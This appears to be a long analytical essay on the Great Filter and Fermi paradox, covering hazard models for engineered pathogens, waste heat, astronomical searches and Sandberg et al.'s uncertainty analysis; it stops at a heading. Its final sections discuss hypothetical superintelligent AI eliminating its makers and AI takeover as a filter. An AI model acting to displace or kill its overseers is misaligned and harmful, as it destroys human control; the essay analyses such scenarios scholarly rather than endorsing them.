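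Sotos's own model is simpler and harsher, because the first attack ends the civilisation. He supposes that *E* actors, who may be individuals, groups or states, each have the means to end it, and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that one actor does nothing for a year is 1 − *P*. If the actors behave independently, the chance that all of them do nothing for *y* years is

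*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>.

When *P* is small, this is very close to e<sup>−*EPy*</sup>, so the hazard rate is *EP*. Setting *C*(*y*) to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(*EP*), and the average lifetime is about 1/(*EP*).

If a million actors each have a one in a billion chance per year of ending their civilisation, the hazard rate is one in a thousand per year and the median civilisation lasts about 700 years. The number of surviving civilisations halves every 700 years, so after 80 halvings, or 56,000 years, only about one in 10<sup>24</sup> is left. Sotos points out that this is as severe as a Great Filter would need to be.

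The model is easy to apply to other cases. The first row below covers nuclear weapons, for which Sotos counts only the leaders of the United States and Russia.

| Actors (*E*) | Yearly chance per actor (*P*) | Median life | Time until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months |
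| 180,000 | 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 56 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 700 years | 10 years |

#### Where the numbers come from

Sotos uses the figure of 180,000 as a proxy for the number of people who might one day be able to make such a pathogen. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The results contained about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on at least five papers.

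This is a count of people who publish on genetics, hardly any of whom could end a civilisation. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. In his model, an actor must also be able to make the weapon and deliver it in sufficient quantity, and the weapon must never fail. By that definition, *E* may well be zero for pathogens today, because it is so hard for any disease to reach everyone. He calls the count a maximum because some authors use more than one name, but using several names can also make the count too low, since someone who splits eight papers evenly between two names is left out. The count also misses people who work in secret.

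Sotos has no data for *P*. Changing *P* from one in ten million to one in a billion lengthens a civilisation's median lifespan a hundredfold, so the model's prediction of decades to centuries for humanity depends largely on a guess about how often people would want to do this. The model is still useful for showing how reliable people would have to be. Sotos imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely write genetic programs for viruses that treat cancer. To keep the risk of disaster below 1 per cent over ten years, each worker's chance of causing one would have to be below one in a billion per year.

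If the number of actors grows by 1 per cent a year, a civilisation's median lifetime falls from 600 years to about 190. The growth has to stop eventually, because at 2 per cent a year a million actors would become ten billion in about 460 years.

#### Defence and escape

Sotos argues that a civilisation could remain vulnerable even as it develops defences, because each defence may work against only one kind of attack. If there are a million possible attacks and each takes a year to counter, the vulnerability could last a million years. Cooper concludes from a theorem of Fred Cohen's about computer viruses that no medical treatment could stop every possible self-copying attack.

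Neither argument shows that defence must fail. A treatment may need to recognise a particular pathogen, but clean air and isolated communities protect people from many pathogens at once. A civilisation can also survive without stopping every possible attack, as long as the attacks people actually launch leave enough survivors.

The settlement of other planets is a bigger problem for the model. Sotos says that each settled planet should count as a separate civilisation with its own *E* and *P*, so the repeated halving applies only while a civilisation stays on one planet. With a hazard rate of one in a thousand a year, 37 per cent of civilisations would still be alive after 1,000 years, and any that had settled other planets by then might be safe. For only one in 10<sup>22</sup> to survive 1,000 years, the hazard rate would have to be about 5 per cent a year, which gives a median life of 14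 years.

Settlements can fail too, but new ones can replace them. If each settlement has a one in a thousand chance of dying each year and founds another every 500 years on average, standard branching-process theory gives the whole line a 50 per cent chance of never dying out. Sotos expects civilisations to master biotechnology long before they travel between stars, which is plausible, but the model needs nearly all of them to die in between. At an annual risk of one in a thousand, that would take tens of thousands of years.

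### What happens if civilisations differ

The figure of one in 10<sup>24</sup> also depends on every civilisation having the same hazard rate. The rates would presumably differ, and even a few civilisations with low rates would greatly raise the share that survives. If one civilisation in a thousand had a hazard rate of one in 100,000 and the rest had Sotos's one in a thousand, about one in 1,750 of all civilisations would survive for 56,000 years.

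A smooth spread of hazard rates has the same effect. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with a mean *m* and a shape *k*. The larger *k* is, the more tightly the rates cluster around the mean, and their standard deviation is *m*/√*k*. A civilisation with hazard rate *h* survives for a time *t* with probability e<sup>−*ht*</sup>. Averaged over the gamma distribution, this becomes

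*S*(*t*) = (1 + *mt*/*k*)<sup>−*k*</sup>.

The figures below come from applying this formula to Sotos's example, with *m* at 0.001 per year and *t* at 56,000 years. They are a new calculation, not a result from Sotos's paper, and the values of *k* are illustrative.

| Shape *k* | Spread of rates (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | Share of civilisations that survive 56,000 years |
|---|---|---|
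| 1 | 100% | 1 in 57 |
| 2 | 71% | 1 in 841 |
| 10 | 32% | 1 in 157 million |
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| All rates identical | 0% | 5 in 10<sup>25</sup> |

When *k* is 1, the filter's strength is less than 2 instead of 24, even though the average hazard rate is the same. A spread of only 10 per cent multiplies the number of survivors by about 100,000.

When some civilisations are more dangerous than others, the dangerous ones die early and leave the safe ones behind. The hazard rate for this kind of mixture therefore falls with time, as in *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018). For *k* = 1, it drops from one in 1,000 per year at the start to one in 57,000 among the civilisations left after 56,000 years, even though no individual civilisation has become safer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes this process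 as winnowing and uses it to explain why things that have already lasted a long time often last much longer.

Sotos says that a spread of values around the mean of *P* would make survival less likely, which seems to contradict this. He is right about differences between actors within one civilisation. The chance that none of them acts is the product of their separate chances of not acting, and for a given mean that product is greatest when all are equally dangerous. But the effect is tiny. With a million actors and a mean yearly chance of one in a billion, the most uneven case has one actor with a yearly chance of one in a thousand and 999,999 who would never act. The civilisation's median life is then about four months shorter than if all the actors were equally dangerous.

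Sotos's own example is an actor who learns the technology specifically to end civilisation, so that *P* is 1. Such a person is certain to end the civilisation, but mainly because adding them raises the mean of *P* a thousandfold. Differences between civilisations, by contrast, raise the chance of long survival. If half of them had a hazard rate of two in a thousand and the other half had none, the mean would still be one in a thousand, but half would survive indefinitely.

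The gamma calculation allows some hazard rates to be arbitrarily close to zero, which increases the number of long-term survivors. Ord shows that if every rate is above some fixed minimum, the number of survivors eventually falls exponentially again. For example, if no civilisation could get its rate below one in 2,000 a year, fewer than one in a trillion would last 56,000 years. Sotos's filter can therefore work even if civilisations differ, as long as they all face a danger that none of them can reduce below a certain level.

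It is much harder to say whether such a minimum exists than whether the average danger is high. Sotos leaves open whether anything short of perfect surveillance of every actor could bring *P* to zero. But a civilisation could also keep *E* low by restricting the technology or building good enough defences, and would need to do so only until it had spread to other planets. To rule this out, someone would have to show that no form of government and no kind of mind could do it.

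### The heat of a growing civilisation

Thermodynamics sets one limit that applies to every civilisation. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the extra greenhouse gases. But Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use keeps growing by about 1 per cent a year, waste heat alone will make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Switching to nuclear power would not help, because it also produces heat.

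If *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the sunlight that reaches the planet and *A* is the share it reflects, the temperature rises from *T* by a fraction

Δ*T*/*T* = (1 + 4*Q*/[(1 − *A*)*S*])<sup>1/4</sup> − 1.

Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. A rise of about 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and a rise of about 42°C could make the planet lose its water. According to the formula, these rises would require about 20 and 170 watts of waste heat per square metre. If waste heat grew by 1 per cent a year from today's 0.04 watts per square metre, it would reach the two levels in about 630 and 840 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would take half as long.

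Solar power delays this a little. Panels heat the planet only by absorbing light that it would otherwise reflect, which for the Earth is at most 30 per cent of the energy they collect. At 1 per cent annual growth, cutting the heat to 30 per cent adds only about 120 years. Solar power on the ground also cannot exceed the sunlight that falls on the planet.

Waste heat makes a poor filter, however, because the danger builds up slowly and a civilisation can avoid it by using less energy. Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes: the civilisation grows until it dies, stops growing, or moves its energy use into space. It might also block some of the planet's sunlight. Slower growth delays the danger proportionally, so at 0.1 per cent a year the 6°C level is over 6,000 years away. Even a collapse could save the species by cutting its energy use.

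The heat limit does affect the timing of other filters. A civilisation cannot stay on one planet for 56,000 years and keep increasing its energy use by 1 per cent a year. If it moves into space, it may get out of reach of an engineered pathogen. If it stops growing, it may survive for a very long time without becoming conspicuous, in which case we would see no sign of it even though nothing had destroyed it.

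### Which inventions the models favour

In Sotos's model, a technology is most dangerous when many people can use it. If two leaders with nuclear weapons each have a one in 2,000 chance per year of starting a fatal war, the hazard rate is one in 1,000 per year. For a million actors to produce the same rate, each one's yearly chance must be 500,000 times smaller. Two leaders can also watch each other and negotiate, which is impossible among a million strangers.

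Luck also matters less to a civilisation's survival when the technology is widely held. If only two people can end a civilisation, some civilisations will happen to have two cautious leaders for a long time. With a million such people, individual differences average out, and the danger depends on how common certain motives are in the species. This makes a minimum hazard rate more plausible, though species could still differ in their motives, laws and defences.

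In these models, engineered pathogens are therefore a stronger candidate than nuclear weapons. Sotos also has a good argument that biotechnology would be universal. Living things must pass on information to evolve, no way of passing it on is perfect, and so every species will have inherited diseases that it wants to cure. The knowledge needed for a cure can also help someone cause harm. He thinks replicating machines could be just as dangerous if many people had them, but leaves them aside because a species has less reason to develop them.

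Self-improving AI fits the model less well. Sotos counts machines as actors if they could end a civilisation, and *E* could grow quickly once people could copy a dangerous system. But his actors behave independently, while different developers may use similar methods and make the same mistake. A thousand developers may be little more dangerous than one if those methods are safe, but the first success could be fatal if they are not. Garrett treats AI as a single obstacle that nearly every civilisation fails to pass. Physics experiments are also all-or-nothing, and genetically engineered successors would arrive over generations, so no single act would trigger the disaster.

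Sotos assumes that the first use of a pathogen ends a civilisation, so the high score for pathogens comes from how often someone might use them. He counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate, so a disease could end one by wrecking industry without killing everyone. The survivors might then rebuild. If each recovery took 1,000 years and the next collapse came 1,000 years after that on average, their civilisation would be detectable about half the time for as long as they kept recovering.

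## Astronomical searches for living and dead civilisations

Astronomers could detect a civilisation by its signals, by the heat of its machines, or by the damage it did to its planet when it died. They have found none of these. The strength of this evidence depends on the range of each search, and most searches would have missed a civilisation like ours even around fairly close stars.

### Radio and laser signals

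*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites an estimate that radio emissions like ours are detectable from about 59 light years away. A deliberate message from a powerful transmitter, like the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, would be detectable from farther away, with estimates ranging from about 100 to 4,800 light years. Whole-sky surveys may be much less sensitive. Beyond roughly a thousand light years, gas between the stars may also make a signal flicker, so astronomers who detected it once might never find it again. Searches for laser flashes could detect megajoule pulses sent from a ten-metre telescope up to about 200 light years away.

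These are short distances in a Galaxy 100,000 light years across. In one calculation, Sandberg and colleagues treat the searches as a check of 1,000 random stars. If a million of the Galaxy's assumed 300 billion stars had detectable civilisations, the check would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. With 100 million such stars, the chance would be 28 per cent.

### Waste heat from galaxies

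A civilisation would give off heat even if it switched off its transmitters. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation might surround its star with structures, now called Dyson spheres, that collect the star's light. They would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation. If a civilisation did this to most of the stars in a galaxy, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared.

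In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues published a search for galaxies in which a civilisation uses much of the starlight, based on data from WISE, an infrared space telescope. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the search covered about 100,000 galaxies and ruled out any civilisation using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. The data were consistent with use of more than 50 per cent in only a small number of galaxies.

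When a search of 100,000 galaxies finds none that a civilisation has taken over, the true share of such galaxies is below about 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 billion stars in each galaxy, fewer than one star in about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> has produced such a civilisation. The survey therefore supports a filter of about 15.5 orders of magnitude, with the early and late steps combined. Hanson's figure of 22 also assumes that astronomers would have noticed an expansion in any galaxy outside the survey. Civilisations that used only a tenth of their galaxy's light could be common without contradicting the result.

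### Waste heat from single stars

Project Hephaistos looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars in our own Galaxy. The team searched about 5 million stars for ones that look normal in visible light but too bright in the infrared (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, *Project Hephaistos*, 2026). These stars lie within about 1,000 light years, and seven became candidates (*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, 2025). All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. Infrared radiation made up roughly 7 to 17 per cent of their total output.

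Dust from colliding planets can produce a similar excess, but astronomers had never seen that much dust around an M dwarf with no signs of youth. A simpler possibility was that each star happened to lie in front of a distant, dusty galaxy. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the two wavelengths the team used, and about 12 at the other, so it could not separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it.

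Radio astronomy provided the first support for this explanation. Three of the seven candidates have a radio source within about 5 arcseconds, whereas only about 0.5 per cent of M dwarfs emit detectable, persistent radio waves. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) then checked older images of nine candidates, including some outside the original seven. It found significant contamination in two and weaker signs of it in five. The other two, D and I, showed no obvious contamination.

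Zackrisson and colleagues observed candidates D and E in 2025 with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which takes much sharper images. They found that a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star accounts for the extra infrared. Candidate I looked clean in the older images, but so did D, so candidate I may also have a background galaxy that those images missed.

The project can detect only Dyson spheres that intercept a fair share of a star's light, and it rejects stars that look young, because their dust produces the same kind of infrared excess. Even if every candidate turns out to be a background galaxy, the project will not have ruled out Dyson spheres around the 5 million stars.

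### What a dying civilisation would look like

*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) considers how Earth would look from another star if humans destroyed themselves. Most of the traces would be in the atmosphere. When a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through the planet's air, and each gas absorbs particular colours.

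A nuclear war would produce a very faint flash of gamma rays. The world's weapons hold about 10<sup>19</sup> joules, while a gamma-ray burst, one of the most violent explosions in the universe, releases about 10<sup>44</sup>. Stevens and colleagues estimate that a war on Earth would look as bright as a relatively near gamma-ray burst only from about eight times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is inside Saturn's orbit. We could detect a war around another star only if the explosions released at least a billion times as much energy as the world's weapons hold.

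The aftermath of a nuclear war would be easier to see than the explosions. Radioactive fallout would make the upper air glow green, about ten times as brightly as usual, for several years. The explosions would also damage the ozone layer. But dust and smoke would partly hide both effects, and dust alone would not show that a war had happened, because an asteroid impact can raise it too. Astronomers would therefore need to have observed the planet before the war and to find several of these changes in quick succession.

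After a plague, microbes decomposing the bodies would release methane and a sulphur gas that soon breaks down and leaves ethane. If only people died, the extra gases would be gone within about a year, and scavengers would reduce the amount released. If the disease killed all animals, there would be about a hundred times as much dead matter, and the trace could last for 30 years. Stevens and colleagues did not model the death of plants, which far outweigh animals. Mirror bacteria that also killed forests might leave a longer-lasting trace.

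Replicating machines that consumed the living world would leave dust in the air and dunes of tiny grains. The grains would cast shadows on one another, which disappear when the light comes from directly behind the observer. The planet would therefore brighten just before it passed behind its star, as the Moon brightens by about 40 per cent when it is nearly full. But the Earth reflects only about one ten-billionth as much light as the Sun emits, so no current telescope could measure this brightening for a planet like ours.

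Stevens and colleagues estimate that the grains would stay visible for several thousand years before ending up on the seabed. That seems too long on their own assumptions. A quarter of Freitas's 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter is 250 billion tonnes, which would be gone in 250 years at a billion tonnes a year, roughly what the Sahara loses.

Industrial pollution may last much longer. Stevens and colleagues cite a calculation that JWST could detect CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, at ten times their level on Earth. Some CFCs break down within decades, while others last for up to 100,000 years. If a planet had only the long-lived ones, its inhabitants must have stopped making CFCs, either because they died out or banned them, as humans largely have.

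| Cause | Main trace | How long it lasts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Glowing air, damaged ozone, dust | Up to 5 years | An asteroid impact, for the dust |
| Plague that kills only people | Ethane and methane | Up to 1 year | Other sources of methane |
| Plague that kills all animals | Ethane and methane | Up to 30 years | Natural mass extinction |
| Replicating machines | Dust and fine sand | Over 1,000 years, or perhaps a few hundred | Natural dust and sand |
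| Air pollution | CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years | A living civilisation |
| Colliding satellites | A ring of debris | Up to 100,000 years | Natural rings |
| Nuclear waste dumped into a star | Rare elements in its light | Over 100,000 years | A living civilisation |
| Destruction of a planet | A disc of rubble around the star | Up to 100,000 years | Colliding planets |

The durations are mostly estimates by Stevens and colleagues, which do not cover physics accidents. If an experiment turned a planet into a small black hole, its mass and its pull on its star would stay much the same, but it would no longer dim the star when it passed in front. The black hole would be very hard to recognise as a once-inhabited planet.

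#### The odds of seeing one

Stevens and colleagues expected JWST to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets mainly around small stars about 33 light years away. Only about 400 of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars lie within that distance. If every dying civilisation left a trace for 30 years, about eight million civilisations would have to die in the Galaxy each year for one trace to be visible within that distance at a typical moment. Yet the Galaxy makes only between 2 and 16 Suns' worth of new stars a year.

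Looking for longer-lasting traces does not help much. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, traces that last 100,000 years would be present on about 1,000 planets at any time, and the nearest would be roughly 2,000 light years away. The failure to find dead civilisations is therefore almost no evidence against nuclear war or engineered plagues as filters. Either would silence a civilisation, but astronomers currently have no practical way to check whether either has happened elsewhere.

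### Multiplying uncertainties instead of guesses

We need a late filter to explain why we see no other civilisations only if we had good reason to expect them. Sandberg and colleagues argue that we did not. People who use the Drake equation usually multiply together one best guess for each factor, which treats very uncertain numbers as if they were known.

They illustrate the mistake with a simple model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>-44</sup>. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases, because a few low draws are enough to make the product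 tiny.

Scott Alexander makes the same point in *SSC Journal Club*. If God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average number is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues gave most of the factors a range in which every power of ten is equally likely. *L*, for instance, ranges from 100 years to 10 billion years. The origin of life is far more uncertain, because it depends on how often the right chemical accident happens, in what volume of material and over how long. They set the median number of times life starts on a habitable planet at one, which is generous, but gave the number a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

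"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a mean of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but a median of only 0.32. It gives a 52 per cent chance that the expected number, *N*, is below one, which it treats as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. It also gives a 38 per cent chance that *N* is below 10<sup>-10</sup>, which would leave us alone in the observable universe. Randomly combining other researchers' published guesses instead gives chances of 30 and 10 per cent.

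They then asked how each kind of silence should change the estimates.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median share of habitable planets with life (*f*<sub>l</sub>) | Median *L* (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 450,000 |
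| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the 2015 survey | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 900,000 |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>-38</sup> | 1,000,000 |

The silence greatly lowers the estimate of how often life arises (*f*<sub>l</sub>) but hardly changes the estimate of *L*, because a low enough *f*<sub>l</sub> could leave the Galaxy empty, while a short *L* could not if life and intelligence arise easily. If ten stars form each year and every one of them produces a civilisation, 1,000 civilisations will exist at any time even if each lasts only a century. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Sandberg adds that a filter in the past would not make us safe.

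The last row is weaker evidence about late filters than it seems. Its formula uses *N*/*L*, the rate at which civilisations appear, so *L* cancels out and the evidence could not have changed the estimate of *L*. The formula also assumes that civilisations go on to settle the Galaxy, which a late filter would prevent. The row for the 2015 survey assumes a 1 per cent chance that a civilisation takes over its galaxy.

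But the conclusion does not depend on those two rows. Let *Q* again be the chance that a civilisation at our stage expands. If *Q* might be as low as 10<sup>-7</sup>, while *f*<sub>l</sub> might be as low as 10<sup>-100</sup>, most combinations that leave the sky empty have a tiny *f*<sub>l</sub>. Someone who thought *Q* was as uncertain as *f*<sub>l</sub> would have to lower their estimates of both. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the early factors were uncertain by less than seven powers of ten.

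### How uncertain is the origin of life?

The range for *f*<sub>l</sub> may be too wide. It is based partly on the time a protein would need to find its folded shape by random search, but early chemistry may have had shortcuts that nobody has discovered.

The choice makes a great difference. If life starts on between 1 and 100 per cent of habitable planets, with every power of ten equally likely, and the other ranges stay the same, the chance that *N* is below one falls from 52 to about 20 per cent. *N* can then never be below 10<sup>-7</sup>, so we could not be alone in the observable universe. (This calculation is new, not from the paper.) Even the lowest value in every range would give about ten civilisations in the history of each galaxy, or a million in the galaxies of the 2015 survey. None of them took over its galaxy, so a late filter would again be a serious explanation. This assumes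 that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand planets with life, which is also far from certain.

The main evidence that life starts easily is that it appeared early in the Earth's history. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued from this in 2002 that life probably arises on at least 13 per cent of planets like ours. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that their method starts by treating every probability of life arising, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption gives a 99 per cent chance that life arises on more than one planet in a hundred before any geological evidence is considered.

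Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, starts with even less confidence than Sandberg and colleagues. His method gives frequencies from 10<sup>-10</sup> to 10<sup>-100</sup> about as much weight as those from 10<sup>-100</sup> to 10<sup>-1,000</sup>. He finds an 18 per cent chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, or between 1.4 and 47 per cent on other assumptions. These figures mostly reflect how little we know, but they make it hard to insist that the silence requires a late filter.

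### What a discovery would change

Finding life on another planet would reduce this ignorance. In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover reported a possible sign of past life in a Martian mudstone. The rock contains organic carbon and spots of two iron minerals that microbes can produce on Earth, but chemistry without life might also produce these minerals. The rover's sample of the rock is still on Mars, so laboratories on Earth cannot yet test it.

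Even a confirmed discovery of microbes on Mars would matter here only if they had originated separately from life on Earth. Rocks from Mars have landed on Earth and might have carried microbes with them. If Martian life shared our genetic code, it would probably be related to us and tell us little about how easily life begins. Left-handed DNA would be good evidence of a second origin.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the main obstacle is the origin of life, a 15 per cent chance that it is a later step in evolution, and a 5 per cent chance that it is a late filter. Discovering that life began independently on Mars would nearly eliminate the first possibility and raise the chance of a late filter to about 25 per cent. All the technological candidates would become more likely together, so the discovery would do little to rank them.

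*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) shows that such results depend on the starting assumptions. If the chances of life, of intelligence and of later expansion are unrelated, and any value of each is equally likely, finding life elsewhere lowers the expected chance of expansion. But if the three chances tend to be high or low together, the same discovery could be good news, and it must be if they are always equal. A strong link seems unlikely, because chemistry that favours the first cells would do little to protect an industrial society from its own weapons.

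Oxygen in the air of many planets around other stars would be stronger evidence than microbes on Mars that life often begins. It would also suggest that life often develops photosynthesis. Astronomers would first have to rule out other sources of the oxygen, such as starlight splitting water vapour. Even then, the oxygen would not show that complex life is common. Wilman and colleagues note that oxygen built up on Earth about 2.4 billion years ago, some 600 million years before the oldest known fossils of complex cells. They expect a late filter close to our stage to leave many living planets and few or no detectable civilisations, but we would see the same pattern if intelligence rarely evolved.

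Ruins would be more direct evidence of a technological filter. If astronomers found one dead civilisation among the 400 nearest stars, they could roughly estimate that there are 250 million in the Galaxy. None has visibly taken over the Galaxy, so the late filter would have a strength of about 8. An estimate from one case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but each factor of ten would change the strength by only about one. Astronomers might not be able to tell what ended the civilisation, because most of the longest-lasting traces come from ordinary industry.

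A confirmed Dyson sphere would be evidence against a strong filter. Finding one among the 5 million stars that Project Hephaistos examined would suggest that the Galaxy contains about 20,000, built by civilisations that had survived their dangerous inventions or by the machines that replaced them.

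## Whether a hostile successor would leave the sky silent

A Dyson sphere would look much the same whether a living species had built it or the machines that replaced one. An empty sky is therefore evidence against both kinds of builder. Hanson drew the consequence for AI in a parenthesis: the disaster that stops other civilisations "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, turned the remark into an argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

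1. A machine that can displace a technological species could also spread to other stars.
2. If there have been many such machines, at least some of them would have spread.
3. A machine that spread would be visible from here, or would have reached us already.
4. We see no such machine, and none has taken over the Earth.

An AI that kills its makers and then spreads has completed Hanson's chain in their place. The sky is silent, so few such AIs have arisen within range, and they can't be what stops most civilisations.

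The first premise is strong for a machine that has taken over an industrial economy. To outlive its makers, it must run mines, power stations and chip factories without them, and it would need much the same skills to settle around another star. Energy is no great obstacle. Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules. Humanity now uses that much in about two seconds. A real launch would waste some energy and the probe would need more to slow down, but the energy available would still far exceed the amount needed.

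The third premise is weaker, because searches for waste heat would miss modest engineering even in the galaxies they cover. "Visible" therefore has to mean conspicuous expansion. But machines might also come from much farther away. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper by the astronomer David Kipping, which starts from an old estimate that probes could fill the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Machines could presumably survive the longer journeys between galaxies too, so Kipping asks whether we should expect to see whole galaxies that they have overrun.

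### How many successors the silence allows

Suppose that *n* successors have arisen within range and that each spreads visibly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that none does, leaving the sky silent, is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 0.01, that chance is about 37 per cent for a hundred successors but only about 0.004 per cent for a thousand. For silence to have at least a 5 per cent chance, *q* can be no more than about 3/*n*, or three in a million if there are a million successors.

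The same *q* limits how strong a filter AI can be. If AI displaces a share *k* of civilisations and all the others go on to expand, the filter's strength is

*F* = −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *k* + *kq*).

If AI displaced 999,999 of every million civilisations and none of the successors spread, AI's strength as a filter would be 6. If one successor in a hundred spread, the strength would fall to 2, however deadly AI was to its makers.

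These figures depend on successors being independent, but a common cause may stop all of them. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that 1,000 hostile AIs have arisen in the Galaxy, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to there having been none. If each AI independently has a 1 per cent chance of spreading visibly, the silence should cut that confidence to about 0.4 per cent. But if the same person thinks there is a one in ten chance that some common cause prevents every AI from spreading visibly, the confidence falls only to 91 per cent.

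AI therefore works as a filter only if there is a reason that keeps nearly all successors at home. Some of the possible reasons would make AI irrelevant. A comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the forum version of Lewis's essay, suggests that the smallest self-sustaining industry may be too large to fit in a starship. If so, no civilisation could settle other stars, and the sky would be silent even if AI had never harmed anyone.

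### Engineered descendants

The argument applies equally to genetically engineered people who displace the original species, since they would take over its launch sites and probably its reasons for travelling. Long life would make interstellar travel easier. A voyage of ten light years at one per cent of light speed takes 1,000 years, and if ageless travellers had a one in a thousand risk of dying each year, about 37 per cent of them would survive it.

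Living successors explain the silence even less well than machines do. A long-lived species with few children might have little interest in new planets, but this would explain the silence only if it were true of nearly every such species. Some of the arguments for AI as an explanation also don't apply to living successors. For example, machines might shut down after their makers died, but a living species would be unlikely to die out for that reason.

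### Wars that destroy both sides

Garrett describes one way AI could end a civilisation and leave nothing behind. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups might build it into their weapons and let it make defence decisions in real time. Because it decides so quickly, a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended and end in a nuclear war that destroyed both the makers and their machines.

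Garrett also considers a superintelligent AI that eliminates its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. He doubts that such an AI would need its makers, and accepts that a machine civilisation could spread throughout the Galaxy, so this ending need not leave the sky silent. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that if machines had spread in this way, we should be able to see what they were doing.

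Only mutual destruction would explain the silence, but a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, as any other nuclear war would. They could rebuild and reach the same stage again. Suppose nine attempts in ten end in mutual destruction, and the tenth produces either a lasting civilisation or a lasting machine. After seven attempts, more than half of all species would have produced one or the other.

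An AI might also kill its makers while it still needed them, or people might use one to make a fatal pathogen. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to either case, because no successor would remain. But to explain a silent sky, the same blunder or crime would have to occur in nearly every civilisation.

Garrett recommends settling other planets as protection. Settlements would help against a war, but a commenter on Centauri Dreams points out that superintelligent machines could reach a colony before the colonists did. An AI that pursued people to other planets would already have begun to spread through space.

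*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* concludes that either AI takeovers destroy the AI along with its makers or, more likely, humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to reach our level of technology.

### Machines that stop when their makers die out

Dougan, in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), proposes depopulation as a gentler filter. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan projects the figure will eventually settle near 1.35. The population would then fall tenfold every 150 years, to 10 million in 2549 and 10,000 in about 3000. If the figure settled at 0.6 instead, 10,000 people would remain by 2434.

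Dougan expects other species to follow the same path. Any species that builds a civilisation will have few predators, and will probably learn to save its young from disease and to control its own reproduction. As it grows richer, its members will have more and more to do with their lives besides raising offspring. Machines will do a growing share of the work, but he thinks they will remain tools and will stop working when the last of their makers dies.

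The projection applies one fertility rate to everybody, which is a serious weakness over a thousand years. If one person in a thousand belonged to a community that grew by 1 per cent a year, its 10 million members would become 10 billion in about 700 years. Dougan thinks a population recovery is possible but sees no evidence for it. Extinction, however, would require every such community to stop growing.

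The claim about machines is harder still to accept. They would have to run farms, power stations and repair shops for centuries, for a shrinking number of elderly people. Machines that could do this would not obviously depend on the last person, and might continue following their last instructions. The species would also have hundreds of years to launch probes, which would keep going after their makers died. In any case, Dougan's machines never turn against anyone, so his filter is low fertility, not AI.

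### No wish to expand

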